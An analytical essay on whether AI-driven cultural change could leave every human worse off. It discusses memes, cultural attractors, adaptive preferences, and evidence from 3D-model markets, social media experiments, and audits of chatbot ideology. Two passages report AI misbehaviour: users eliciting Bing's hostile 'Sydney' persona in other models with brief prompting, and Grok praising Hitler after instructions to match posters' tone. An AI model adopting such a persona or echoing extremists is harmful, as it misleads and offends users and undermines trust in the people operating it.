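In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud outlines how he expects trouble to begin. For a long and comfortable period, goods become very cheap and nobody has much reason to take anything from humans. Eventually land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce. A family living happily on an acre of land may then look "criminally decadent", because the same energy and sunshine could run millions of artificial minds that seem to deserve it more. A rising land tax could be enough to push the family out. Duvenaud points out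 that some people already defend property taxes because they encourage older couples to leave houses that are too big for them.

Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, thought the humans would surely have made a deal by then. Earth holds a negligible share of the resources in space, so the machines would lose almost nothing by leaving it to them. Duvenaud asked who would sign such a deal. In his analogy, a monkey living beside a growing city is safe if one government decides to protect the forest. If nobody is in charge, whoever owns the next plot has a good reason to build on the last few trees, even if the city as a whole would lose little by leaving them. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep even a small income forever, and thought only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

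He has the same fear about a human market for films and songs, whose size matters less to the argument than its safety. A market can be a tiny part of a huge economy and still give its customers everything they want. One reader of Davidson's post argued this using the example of Voltaire. French aristocrats read him although he attacked their privileges, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI could supply plenty of wit to every side. Even if people who favoured humanity paid for only 1% of the new works, these might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and audiences could choose the ones they preferred. The argument holds up well if people are free to choose and can tell which works are good for them, but it does not address the risk that someone seizes property the market depends on, such as the land under a cinema.

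Owners value culture partly because other people take part in it. A rich woman whose fortune has grown 5,000-fold can commission operas for herself, but if she wants her neighbours to care about opera too, she has to compete for their time, which is still limited to 24 hours a day. Her success depends more on how much she can spend compared with everyone else, so a falling share of wealth could reduce her influence over the culture around her even as her own entertainment improves.

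Someone must also receive whatever the original owners lose. The recipients could be other humans, in which case one elite would replace another, as happened when the aristocracy declined. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations run by AI but owned by people. It concedes that AI systems could come to control a large part of the economy, but argues that a human owner would not be inclined to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals. That is probably true of owners who pay attention, though Douglas's remark about his own shares suggests that many don't. Millidge himself sees little direct economic reason to build AI systems that pursue their own ends. He thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies that allow their systems slightly more independence each year.

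The leak would lead to a culture that benefits nobody only if the lost wealth ended up in assets that no human ultimately owns and the owners' remaining wealth stopped buying them a good life. The second could happen if they could no longer afford scarce things such as land, if nobody enforced their property rights, or if the culture around them led them to spend their wealth on things that make them worse off. Millidge thinks AI systems could build up wealth of their own, but he also expects humans who start with plenty of capital, and look after it, to live very well for a long time.

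## Whether a change in culture can benefit nobody

When Roger asked where the money went, he made the common assumption that if a society changes for the worse, somebody must be gaining from it. Detectives make a similar assumption when they ask who benefits from a crime. If this assumption is right, no culture could fail every human being, and anyone who describes such a culture has overlooked somebody who gains from it.

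People can mean different things when they say that a change in culture benefits nobody. They may mean that nothing gains from it, or that only something nonhuman does. Or they may mean that some people get ahead of their rivals, but everybody, including those who get ahead, does worse than they could have done.

### Changes that help nothing and nobody

Small cultural changes that benefit nobody happen all the time. Dawkins (1976), in *The Selfish Gene*, introduced the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, and in a note to the 1989 edition he applied it to "Auld Lang Syne". Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins thinks the extra words spread because the *s* and *k* in "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who doesn't know the song hears the one singer in twenty who adds them and copies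 the mistake. Nobody prefers the new version or earns anything from it. So we can explain why a cultural variant spread without a functional explanation, which would have to identify someone who gained from it.

Large and harmful changes are different, because harm usually creates an opportunity for somebody. When he first wrote the book, Dawkins assumed that an unwanted program spreading between computers would have to begin as a copying error. By 1989, malicious programmers were writing and releasing viruses, and he foresaw a new profession of "software doctors" who would earn a living by removing them. The Xhosa cattle-killing, Kulveit's example of a belief that ruined its believers, benefited British colonists, who ended up with much of the land and employed starving survivors.

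But an income that comes from harm isn't always a benefit. In a world without viruses, the software doctor would probably write other programs for similar pay, and her own files would be safe, so viruses may leave her slightly worse off. The colonists are a stronger counterexample, because they gained land that the Xhosa would otherwise have kept. Anyone who claims that a change in culture benefited nobody should therefore look mainly for people who took something scarce from others, rather than people who found work in the aftermath.

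### When the answer to "who benefits?" is an idea

Dawkins argued that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself". He doubted that priests were clever enough to have designed the threat of hell fire, and thought it more likely that the idea lasted because it is so frightening. He explained celibacy in the same way. A gene for celibacy would soon die out, but the custom could spread if priests without families have more time to recruit boys who haven't yet decided what to do with their lives.

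In *The Evolution of Culture*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1999) generalized this way of thinking. He begins with an ant that keeps climbing a stalk of grass because a parasitic worm, a fluke, has invaded its brain. The fluke can reproduce only inside a sheep, which may swallow the ant along with the grass. The climb does the ant no good, so asking what the ant gains cannot explain it. Dennett suggests that people who study culture often make the same mistake by assuming that a custom must help those who follow it.

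Dennett calls the meme itself the "ultimate beneficiary" of its success. He presents this as a point of view for comparing explanations, and he accepts that people keep much of their culture simply because they like it. He sorts memes the way biologists sort organisms that live with a host. Parasites harm the host, commensals don't affect it, and mutualists help it. A better fishhook, for example, is a mutualist. He compares other memes to rats, which thrive among people who are trying to get rid of them.

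The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson study harmful cultural variants without relying on memes. Their best-known case is the fall in birth rates in rich countries. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. People who delay having children to study and advance their careers are more likely to reach prominent positions. Others imitate prominent people and adopt the beliefs that helped them succeed, even though people with those beliefs tend to have smaller families. The Amish and the Hutterites have customs that block this imitation, and they still have large families despite considerable wealth.

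Boyd and Richerson call the fall in fertility a spectacular maladaptation, but they are measuring its effect on genes. A woman with one child and a job she loves may have a much better life than her grandmother, who had nine children and no choice about it. Dennett also defines a parasite by its effect on the host's fitness, roughly the chance of leaving descendants. By that definition, the habit of taking contraceptive pills is a parasite even if people are grateful for it. Evidence that "maladaptive" culture spreads is therefore not by itself evidence that culture makes people worse off.

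In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) say that cultural evolution often exacts "savage costs in the currency of human misery". They also doubt that anyone can steer it very far, and point out that Gandhi could neither keep India's Muslims from leaving nor persuade Hindus to reform the caste system. But this doubt is about whether people can control culture, not whether they benefit from it. Many people benefited from the caste system whether or not any of them could have changed it.

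Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that people haven't evolved to resist harmful culture because they can't get the benefits of learning from others unless they are fairly credulous. Developing a mariner's compass that a helmsman could steer by, for example, took many innovators, spread over centuries and from China to Europe, and each had to accept most of the earlier makers' work without checking it. The same trust also leads people to adopt bad beliefs. In one experiment that Hanson quotes from their book, people took up opinions about student activism as readily from an expert on the Ming dynasty as from an expert on student activism. Boyd and Richerson think evolution could reduce this weakness but couldn't remove it without also removing the benefits of learning from others.

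So a person can gain from her culture as a whole while parts of it harm her. Showing that an entire culture benefits nobody would take more than a few examples of parasitic parts. One would have to show that, compared with what people could have had instead, the culture harms them more than its medicine, recipes and songs help them.

### Whether people copy ideas at all

A more basic problem with the idea that memes benefit from being copied is that people may not copy them. In *Cultural Attractors*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2011) asks why *Little Red Riding Hood* has stayed recognisable through centuries of oral storytelling, even though every teller changes it a little. If the changes went in all directions, the tale would have become unrecognisable long ago. Sperber argues that tellers keep changing it back towards certain forms, which he calls attractors, because those forms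 suit human minds. Someone who had only heard a version that ends with the wolf eating the girl would probably either not retell it or add a rescue.

Tools can stay the same for a similar reason. According to Sperber, Stone Age hunters who learned to make bows from their elders cared more about shooting well than about copying the elders. There aren't many ways to make a good bow, so the bows came out alike.

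In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber had already argued that two items can be very similar, and one can even have helped to cause the other, without the second being a copy. A thought experiment by the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, retold by Boyd and Richerson, helps to show why. Jukeboxes that all hold the same records choose one according to local conditions, so every jukebox in Brazil plays one tune and every jukebox in England plays another. If we add to the original that each jukebox starts only when it hears its neighbour, the tune would seem to a visitor to spread by imitation, although every machine had it from the start.

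If most culture works this way, nothing in it is copied faithfully enough to be the "itself" in "advantageous to itself". Dawkins admitted that he was on shaky ground about how accurately people copy ideas, and he later wrote that he wasn't sure whether human culture meets the conditions for Darwinian evolution. Boyd and Richerson also deny that culture consists of gene-like particles. *Defining and explaining culture* (Claidière and Sperber, 2008) describes much of Sperber's disagreement with Boyd and Richerson as only apparent, though a real one remained about how much attractors matter. Some researchers who use Darwinian methods think both sides worry too much about copying. Gil-White writes in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)* that "replication is a red herring", because selection can build up complex adaptations without it.

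The argument that culture could drift from human interests still holds despite Sperber's objection. It requires that some variants become more common for reasons that have little to do with what is good for people, and attraction can cause this as well as copying can. One of Sperber's own examples is the price tag of $9.99. Prices cluster just below round numbers because a round number would make shoppers think of a higher amount. This works because of a quirk in the shopper's mind, but the quirk presumably helps the shop more than the shopper.

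Sperber's account does change where we should look for the danger. People who retell stories shift them towards forms that humans can remember and enjoy, whereas a language model shifts them according to whatever biases it has. Sperber explicitly set aside printing and internet forwarding, which do make exact copies. When software reposts a video a million times, Dawkins's picture may therefore fit better than it ever did for folk tales, while Sperber's fits paraphrase better. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. With a few lines of prompting, users could get other companies' models to behave the same way. That looks like an attractor, although news stories about Sydney had probably entered the later models' training data, so copying may have played a part too.

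### What can have interests

A thing can benefit only if it has interests. A tune has no desires, feelings, friendships or knowledge, so being sung more or less often is neither good nor bad for it. Even if water is good for a tree that feels nothing, it doesn't follow that being sung is good for a tune. By the same reasoning, dry weather would be good for a forest fire, and nobody thinks a fire benefits from dry weather.

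Dawkins calls purpose "only a metaphor" and explains how to do without it. To say that genes try to increase their numbers means that the genes we see around us tend to be those whose effects increased their numbers. We can restate his remark about culture in the same way, to mean that the customs we see around us tend to be those that lead people to pass them on. This restatement involves no beneficiary, so a change in culture that is good only for a meme does not benefit anything.

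It is harder to say whether a firm can benefit, because a firm can own land, sue people and go bankrupt, and its managers talk about its interests every day. Some philosophers think that a well-organised group can have aims that none of its members hold. But if a firm grows for twenty years while its shareholders, staff, customers and lenders all do worse than they would have done without it, it is hard to identify anyone who has benefited. The law lets a firm claim damages, but the money matters because people eventually receive it or lose it. Such a firm may outcompete its rivals and survive without benefiting anyone.

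AI systems are the most plausible nonhuman beneficiaries. Hedonists hold that an AI system has interests only if it can feel pleasure or pain. If interests lie in getting what one wants, the system must want things in a fuller sense than a thermostat set to twenty degrees does. If interests lie in a list of goods that includes knowledge and achievement, a system that feels nothing might have them, but people who defend such lists usually have living people in mind. Nobody knows which of these conditions AI systems meet.

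Even if AI systems have interests, the culture that spreads among them might not serve those interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect that selection by AI systems could favour variants that the systems can easily understand, that they can easily pass on, or that benefit them. Only the last kind would be good for the systems. An idea could, for example, lead a chatbot to use all its computing power to spread the idea further. If the chatbot can be better or worse off at all, it might then be in the same position as the ant. Someone who claims that machines benefit from a culture would have to show how the machines fare under it and compare that with an alternative, just as we would for people.

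The answer matters a good deal in ethics. If machines can live well, a culture that served only them would be a loss for every human, but the machines would still benefit. People who welcome AI as humanity's successor could therefore accept the whole argument for drift without regretting the outcome.

### Two owners and the choice of alternative

We can describe a change that harms everyone without mentioning machines. Suppose Vera and Hugo own rival video platforms. Each can either show restraint, by recommending videos that viewers are later glad to have watched, or optimise for viewing time. The invented numbers below represent how well each owner's life goes, counting both money and the culture that the owner and their family live in. Vera's number comes first, and higher is better.

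| | Hugo restrains | Hugo optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Vera restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Vera optimises | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Vera does better by optimising whatever Hugo does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if he restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if he optimises. Hugo faces the same payoffs, so both optimise and end up with 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether optimising benefited them depends on the alternative. If both had held back, each would have 3 instead of 2. If Vera had been the only one to hold back, she would have 1, so optimising gained her 1, and the same is true of Hugo. Vera can therefore truthfully tell a journalist that she optimises because it makes her better off, while a historian can correctly write that the race made both owners worse off. If each had a score of 1.5 before the platforms existed, both are also better off than they were then.

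Dawkins describes a similar case in animals, where every individual would do better if all agreed never to escalate a fight than under the mix of behaviour that evolution produces. He calls animals that never escalate "doves". Natural selection can't produce such an agreement because it has no foresight. Dawkins thought people could, since they can imagine the future and "sit down together to discuss ways of making the conspiracy work".

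That raises the question of whether Vera and Hugo can both restrain themselves. If each could inspect the other's recommender and punish cheating, they could simply agree to restraint, and we would wonder why they hadn't. If no agreement or law could ever hold them to it, the outcome of 3 each is unattainable, and it makes little sense to say that they lost it. The claim that everyone loses is most interesting when the better outcome is possible but hard to reach. Most of the dispute between Davidson and his critics is about how hard it is to reach.

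The table also leaves out everyone except the two owners. Suppose that Ines sells both platforms their computing power, and that her wellbeing is 2 if both restrain and 5 if both optimise. She gains from the race, so the two owners can be caught in a collective trap while the culture still benefits someone. For the culture to benefit nobody, Ines would have to lose as well, perhaps because her own children watch the videos and she minds the effect on them more than she values the profit. The audience would have to lose too. This is plausible, since economists have found that many students who use social media would prefer a world in which nobody around them did. But a large economy has many other groups, and any of them might gain.

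### When everyone is satisfied

When we chose the numbers in the table, we assumed that we know what is good for Vera. Suppose that after twenty years of optimised video, everyone's tastes have changed, including Vera's, and nobody misses the old programmes. If we asked Vera and Hugo how their lives were going, both would say 4. This is the hardest objection to the idea of a culture that benefits nobody, because there may be no one left who thinks they have lost anything.

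Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection in a footnote by appealing to how well people fare. To show how far culture shapes wants, they observe that many past societies would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. The appeal to welfare is reasonable, but it fits badly with their definition of alignment, which is based on satisfying wants. By that definition, a culture that led people to want exactly what it supplied would be perfectly aligned. They need a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on people's present wants, which the footnote doesn't provide.

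It doesn't help to ask what people would want without the influence of culture. Dennett mocks the idea that a person stripped of her culture would still be "naked but rational and full of informed desires". He imagines a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook, which inspires her to take a cookery course. The course is so badly run that she organises a student protest, and the protest leads to a career in educational reform and an interest in a law degree. She was born with the sweet tooth but acquired nearly everything else she cares about along the way, so taking all of that away wouldn't reveal her true wants.

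Philosophers and economists studied this problem under the name of adaptive preferences long before it was raised about AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what people can get. Elster doesn't object to a monk deliberately training himself to want less, because the monk knows what he is doing, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing. Elster also doesn't object to preferences that change through learning. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city may prefer the village because she knows both.

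Elster's distinction between learning and resignation suggests a test. If the fox is only resigned to going without grapes, his taste for them should come back when somebody lowers the branch, but not if he has learned that he dislikes them. We could similarly give Vera a few months of the older programmes and see what she chooses afterwards. Her case differs from the fox's, though, because she came to like something plentiful, while he stopped liking something he couldn't reach. If she went back to optimised video, it might be because she prefers it or because the habit is strong.

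In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discusses a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said that they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so they were very unlikely to be that much healthier. They had probably learned to expect less. Sen concludes that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well fed and can move about freely, as well as how satisfied they are.

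Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who has worked with Sen, gives a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they began to demand better. Nussbaum therefore judges a society by a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, friendship, play and some control over one's surroundings. By this standard, a very rich owner who no longer has any say in the life of her society has lost something, whether or not she minds.

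People who use such a list have to explain why it should overrule what someone says about her own life. The philosopher Uma Narayan has objected that outsiders too readily treat women in restrictive cultures as dupes. A woman who partly dislikes her veil may wear it because she has decided that it is the best option she has. We might likewise be too quick to assume that Vera has been fooled, since she may know what her platform has done to her attention and think it was worth it.

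Sen and Nussbaum also had evidence that might not exist in Vera's world. Sen could compare widows with widowers, and Nussbaum could compare the women before and after the programme. If the whole world shared one culture and nobody remembered another, researchers could make no such comparison. They would have to rely on signs that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how long people live and how well they sleep, or on old records of what people used to value.

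Sahoo's claim that cultural drift conceals itself, which he calls the "Reflexivity Problem", is partly about this loss of comparison. He argues that governments should set rules for AI in culture before people's preferences change, because boycotts, elections and public consultations work only if people notice that something is wrong. This would be good advice if drift usually went unnoticed. But he defines memetic capture, his term for the process, partly by people no longer being able to recognise it. Drift that people notice and complain about doesn't count as capture, so we can't use the definition to work out how often drift goes unnoticed.

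Sahoo's closest precedent is recommendation algorithms, which he argues radicalised politics and eroded trust within a decade. Newspapers, parliaments and millions of users complained about social media during that time. People kept using it, but they had the concepts to criticise it, which suggests that a harmful change in culture often leaves people able to object. Treating silence as a sign of capture is also risky, because if complaints show that a culture is harmful and silence shows that it has captured people, nothing could count in the culture's favour.

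Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that doesn't rely on complaints. One part of it divides the time people spend with other people by the total time they spend with people and AI. A woman who spends three hours a day with friends and one with a chatbot scores 0.75. If she adds two more hours with the chatbot and gives up no time with her friends, her score falls to 0.5. The index measures who takes part in culture, so a low score could mean a loss of influence without a loss of welfare. Sahoo accepts that a community might knowingly choose more AI in its culture and lower its own score. He thinks governments should respect that choice while making sure people can still change their minds.

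The most useful question to ask about a satisfied culture is probably whether its members can change their minds. If Vera and her neighbours can see other ways of living, try them, and still come back, it is hard to argue that they have all lost something. Their satisfaction is much weaker evidence against such a loss if the alternatives have disappeared, though a convinced hedonist could still say that nobody has lost anything.

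A change can therefore benefit nothing at all, and the altered song is an example, but this is unlikely to be true of a whole culture, from which people and perhaps machines can gain so much. A change that benefits only an idea also benefits nothing, because ideas have no interests. A culture could benefit only machines if machines can live well, but nobody knows whether they can. The easiest claim to defend is that everybody loses compared with something they could have had. It can be true even if owners honestly report that they are winning, but whoever makes it needs to name the alternative, say what counts as a good life, and check for people like Ines. The claim is also less alarming than it sounds, because the same owners may be richer and happier than their parents were.

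## Evidence on whether owners get the culture they want

Researchers can measure how much money an owner has far more easily than whether she likes the culture around her. Most of the evidence is therefore about narrower questions, such as what sells, what users think of it, and whether an owner who wants different content can get it.

### What sells

Companies that sell advertising in their feeds are making large profits. Meta's profit was more than $170 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. People who sell AI-generated works have generally been less successful, as the small audience for AI-generated music on Deezer suggests.

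CGTrader, an online marketplace where game designers and architects buy 3D models instead of building their own, has published more detailed figures. It began accepting AI-generated models about a year before Rogelberg (2026) wrote about the results in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-generated models accounted for 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* concluded that almost no one was buying them.

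That conclusion is too strong, because the uploads are only one year's new models. Buyers choose from a catalogue of more than two million models, most of them presumably made by people before AI models were allowed. CGTrader says supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If this means the catalogue grew by that much, new models made up about 16% of it by the end of the year and AI-generated ones about 2.7%. That is close to AI's share of purchases, so AI-generated models would have sold about as often as others. If it means uploads grew by 18.5%, the calculation doesn't work. AI's share of purchases also rose during the year, from about 1% to about 3.5%.

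The low revenue from AI-generated models is harder to dismiss, with each bringing in only about 40% as much as the average sale. In CGTrader's survey of computer-graphics buyers, 20% had tried AI-generated models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. Buyers of models for 3D printing were even warier, because a file with a gap in its surface may not print.

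CGTrader has an interest in this story, since most of its stock is made by people. It told its designers that the report portrayed their work as "holding up under pressure". But CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (July 2026) described complaints of a significant drop in sales on CGTrader and its competitor TurboSquid. CGTrader's own figures make the complaints believable. The number of models sold rose by 5.1%, but average prices fell by 9.7%. If those are the prices buyers paid, total revenue fell by about 5%, and if the catalogue grew by 18.5%, revenue per listed model fell by about 20%. Buyers gained from the lower prices, while the average seller lost and the marketplace probably did too. AI can't be the only cause, because people still made more than four fifths of the new models.

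AI-generated work sometimes sells well. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of an online marketplace that let AI-generated art compete with images made by people. Rogelberg reports that buyers there gravitated towards the AI-generated pieces. Small flaws may matter less in a picture for a blog post than in a 3D model, where they can delay a whole production.

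The results for smartphone apps are more like those for the 3D models. Dennis Zhang, a marketing professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Rogelberg that coding agents had increased the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, compared with two years earlier. Yet the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell. Zhang suggests that less experienced people are now making apps, and that some buyers prefer things with a human touch. His results don't show that AI caused the fall, and he thinks the new apps are still useful to somebody.

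These markets support Davidson's argument that a work no human wants will lose money, at least while humans are paying. But the person who made the work bears that loss. A company that charges for an AI image or music generator is paid whether or not anyone buys the results, so its owners can profit from large amounts of content that hardly anyone wants.

Some AI-generated content is made for a client with a clear purpose, such as a candidate who wants to win an election. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported, citing Poynter. The companies that sell the advertising space get paid whoever wins. If both parties spent equally and their advertisements cancelled out, candidates would have to keep spending without gaining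 an advantage, but in 2026 about 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

### What users would pay to be rid of

A platform can be profitable even if many of its users wish it didn't exist. In an experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (published in full as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025, and summarised in *Product market traps in social media*, 2026). To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers suggested they would accept it. A student who exaggerated might therefore miss an offer she would have liked.

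They then asked about a situation in which every participant at the student's university would give up the platform at the same time. The table shows the average answers.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave alone | ask for $55 | ask for $47 |
| Users leave, and others are asked to leave too | ask for $39 | ask for $37 |
| Everyone leaves, according to users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
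| Everyone leaves, according to users and non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wants $55 to quit while others stay but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, a difference of $79. For Instagram the difference is $53. An economist who knew only how much users want for quitting alone would conclude that both platforms make their users better off. Students who used a platform they wished were gone most often did so for fear of missing out, which 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave as their main reason. Non-users disliked the platforms even more, and 83% of those not on TikTok would have paid something for it to disappear from campus.

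The averages are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform, so by this measure most were not trapped. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes but only 33% of TikTok users did, although 60% of TikTok users had been willing to pay for a campus without it. A month's break among friends is very different from a world without TikTok, which may explain part of the gap. Still, students who gave one answer tended to give the other, and only 5% wanted to live without Maps, an app included for comparison because it has no social side. Students are also unusually heavy users who live close together, so the amounts might be quite different for a retired couple.

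This arrangement benefits the owners, since a student who stays on Instagram only because her friends do still sees the advertisements. The experiment therefore supports the Frankfurt School's suspicion that people can use a product willingly without benefiting from it. This conclusion does not require calling the students' needs false, because they said themselves what they would prefer. The experiment also weakens the argument that consumers will keep culture in line with their interests as long as they have money. These students had money and were willing to pay for a campus without TikTok, but no business could sell them one.

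Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed students, so their study doesn't show that owners are trapped too. A shareholder might gladly accept Instagram's effect on her own social life in return for her dividends.

A feed can also give people posts they wouldn't choose. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter for two weeks in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting actions such as whether a user would reply, share or linger. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post, including whether she wanted to see more like it.

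Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. The people who wrote those political posts sounded much angrier (by 0.75), and reading the posts made users angrier (by 0.37) and lowered their opinion of their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Except in politics, then, users got roughly what they wanted, while Twitter's owners got attention they could sell.

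Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by what users said they wanted. This made the feed less angry, but mostly by removing posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. An owner who sincerely wanted to please users might therefore give them a calmer feed that rarely showed them anyone who disagreed with them. But the experiment had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and a real platform might find polite posts from opponents among millions. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

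Twitter's algorithm favoured posts that people reacted to, and people react to posts that annoy them, so it could make politics angrier even if nobody at Twitter wanted that. Whether the owners lost anything depends on how much they minded living in an angrier country, which an audit of the feed cannot measure.

### Whether owners can shape a chatbot's politics

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that people used to fight over how Wikipedia described a controversy, and that they now have reason to fight over chatbots. Anyone who controls how ChatGPT frames a topic more or less sets the default answer. If owners have this power, chatbots from different owners should describe the same people differently.

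Owners do get the culture they want. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. The prompts didn't mention politics or ask for an opinion. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and judged whether the writer seemed to view the person positively or negatively. This is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire, because people often ask a chatbot who somebody is and rarely ask it to agree or disagree with thirty statements.

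American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also answered differently depending on the language of the question, so part of the gap probably comes from what people write in each language. After a chatbot has learned from that text, companies train it to answer in particular ways, which gives them more direct control.

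Comparing companies within one country is a better test of whether owners matter, because the language and government are the same. Google's Gemini was more favourable towards figures associated with equality and the environment, while an early version of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, was more favourable towards those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Although this difference fits what many people would guess about the two companies, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out close to Grok, and Meta's came out close to Gemini. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are bitter rivals who disagree about a great deal, so the similarity between their chatbots would be odd if owners' opinions explained the results.

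Despite their title, Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what causes the differences between models, since companies reveal too little about how they build them. But they suggest commercial reasons for some of the differences. Baidu's model seems designed for customers in China, while Alibaba may want its model to do well in international rankings. Such models would reflect what their owners want to sell, which may have little to do with what they believe.

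Grok's later history shows an owner trying to change a chatbot and getting results he didn't intend. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X (formerly Twitter) asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. The next month, Musk complained that Grok was repeating traditional news media and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler".

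xAI apologised and removed the instructions it held responsible, which by its account had been active for about 16 hours. Some of them told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. It had therefore copied the extremists who wrote to it.

xAI could change what Grok said to millions of people by editing a few lines of text, and could reverse the change within a day. Few newspaper owners have had that much control. But the editing didn't produce the chatbot Musk had asked for, and the results embarrassed his company. The mistake was unusually easy to spot. If the new instructions had made Grok slightly more sympathetic to some bad idea, without any mention of Hitler, users and Musk himself might not have noticed.

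### Whether owners steer the feed

An owner who wants to influence politics would probably have more success with a feed, because people see it without asking a question. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm both on and off.

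Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's views to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching did not change their party loyalties, their dislike of the other party, or their satisfaction with their lives.

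Turning the algorithm off did not reverse any of this. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had already followed conservative activists the algorithm had shown them, and kept seeing those activists' posts. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no political effect. But the people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which might explain some of the asymmetry.

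The evidence that Musk built the feed he wanted is weaker than the evidence that the feed had an effect, even though he endorsed Trump a year later. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that an earlier study found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in six of the seven countries studied, under previous owners who were not known for wanting this. The posts that X's algorithm chose in 2023 also had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the tilt may have come from favouring popular posts.

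The political tilt in content was also small. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up about a third of each. The difference was much larger for posts from news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. That drop would please an owner who dislikes the traditional press, but it would also please one who only wants people to stay on the site, since links to newspapers take them away from it.

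On 22 January 2026, a group dominated by American investors took majority ownership of TikTok in the United States, but the product stayed the same, at least at first. Some users soon complained that the new owners were suppressing criticism of Trump and of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, to please his administration.

*Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), by eight academics, examined the complaints of censorship. They used more than 100,000 videos, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Videos about ICE, Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein did almost vanish on 25 January, but so did videos about recipes and the Oscars. TikTok had reported a server failure that day, and posting recovered within about 24 hours. The academics found no sign of large-scale suppression, but they could not rule out that TikTok had hidden small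 numbers of posts. They also could not rule out that it had hidden criticism of Trump while promoting praise of him, because both would contain the word "Trump".

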